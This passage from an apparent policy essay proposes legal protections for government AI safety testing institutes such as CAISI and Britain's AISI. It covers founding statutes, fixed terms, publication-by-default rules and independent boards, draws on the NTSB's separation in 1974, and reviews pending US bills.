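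A government body can judge a rival country's model fairly if it sets the tests and comparison models in advance, includes domestic models of the same type, and lets an institute in a third country repeat the work. Selective publication is harder to correct. If CAISI reports on Chinese models but not American ones, the public will hear mostly about flaws in Chinese models, even if every test is sound.

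### Seven protections

A founding statute would set out the body's purpose, and ministers would need a vote to remove any part of it. Such a statute would not have guaranteed AISI's work on bias, since a government with a majority can usually change the law, but ministers would have had to defend the change in Parliament. An American statute could also require agencies to obtain CAISI's written advice before they restrict a model on safety grounds. Lutnick could still have imposed the June export controls, but he would first have had to learn whether rival models shared the weakness.

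A fixed term would have protected Burns if the law had allowed dismissal only for a stated cause, such as misconduct. But fixed terms can't stop a director from resigning, as Fall did, or make a president fill the vacancy. A law can limit the harm from a vacancy by naming a deputy who takes over automatically and setting a deadline for the next nomination.

Multi-year funding would help protect the body if a minister, frustrated by a finding, tried to cut its budget. It would also help with recruitment, since few specialists will leave a well-paid job for a post that may disappear in a year. It would not have prevented any of the events described here, because no government cut either institute's budget in response to a finding.

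Publication by default would have dealt directly with the June halt. The law could require the body to publish its assessment within, say, 30 days of a model's release, unless a named official gave a written reason for delay and an end date. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for the records that AI companies would keep of important decisions, under which companies may classify a record's contents but never its existence. If CAISI followed that rule, the public would at least know that it had tested a model and that someone had withheld the result. The rule would not cover the White House's secret testing framework unless Congress extended it to do so.

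An independent board could appoint the director and approve the body's methods. One model is Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. The chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. A board like this would have made Burns's removal much harder, and might have insisted on even-handed questions in the DeepSeek evaluation. But too many of its members could have close ties to the industry, so they would need the same conflict-of-interest rules as the testers.

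The body could report regularly to the legislature, listing every test, every refusal of access and every instruction from a minister, with a secret annex for a few cleared members. With such reports, Congress would have learned of the publication halt in June and would not have had to ask about it in August. Britain's Parliament would have learned which models AISI could not test, a question ministers have avoided.

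The last protection is to place the body outside an economic ministry. The Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with announcing that an American product is dangerous. AISI's parent department also promotes the technology industry. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War. Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, but every department has interests of its own. In 2026 the Department of War was in a legal fight with Anthropic and had labelled the company a supply chain risk, so it would have been a poor choice to oversee tests of Anthropic's models.

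### The transport safety precedent

Congress faced a similar problem with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and recommends changes but can't order anyone to make them. The board began in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, but the pilots managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door, but the regulator settled for voluntary repairs by the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

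The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation. Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other agency, because an accident may expose failings in the regulator. The president nominates the five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allows the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. The transportation secretary must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

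The duty to reply would suit CAISI or AISI particularly well. The government would still make the decision, but a minister who rejected a warning would have to sign a statement of the reasons. For AI, the reply would have to come within days.

The board has advantages that an AI testing body lacks. Its investigators examine wreckage after an accident, when the public wants answers and the law lets them demand evidence. AI testers usually have to warn about harm that has not happened, and they rely on voluntary access to models. A fixed term protects American officials, including board members, only as far as the courts let Congress restrict the president's power to dismiss them. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

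### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would give CAISI a firmer footing in law.

| Proposal | Where CAISI would sit | What else it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | NIST | Create a coalition with allies on AI standards; widen powers to hire experts | Senators introduced it in February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST for now | Order a study of moving CAISI and of giving it more authority | House science committee backed it in June 2026 |
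| Great American AI Act | Outside NIST, but still in the Commerce Department | Have CAISI license private evaluators | Discussion draft |

MeriTalk reports that the Senate bill has supporters in both parties and that a Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024. The bill would exclude China from the coalition on standards unless China met certain trade conditions.

The study in the House bill would compare moving CAISI to another office in the Commerce Department with making it a separate agency within the department. Either change would free the centre from NIST's focus on standards but leave it under the commerce secretary. In 1974 Congress decided that an investigator needed more independence than that. A separate agency would also take longer to set up, and a move could drive away some of the few experts CAISI has left. It would make sense to write CAISI's duties and a publication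 rule into law first, and to move the centre once it has more staff.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats then take over the majority. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, hopes for more attention to consumer protection. The new majority could help a bill to make CAISI permanent, which already has support from both parties. It is less likely to help the Great American AI Act as drafted, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.
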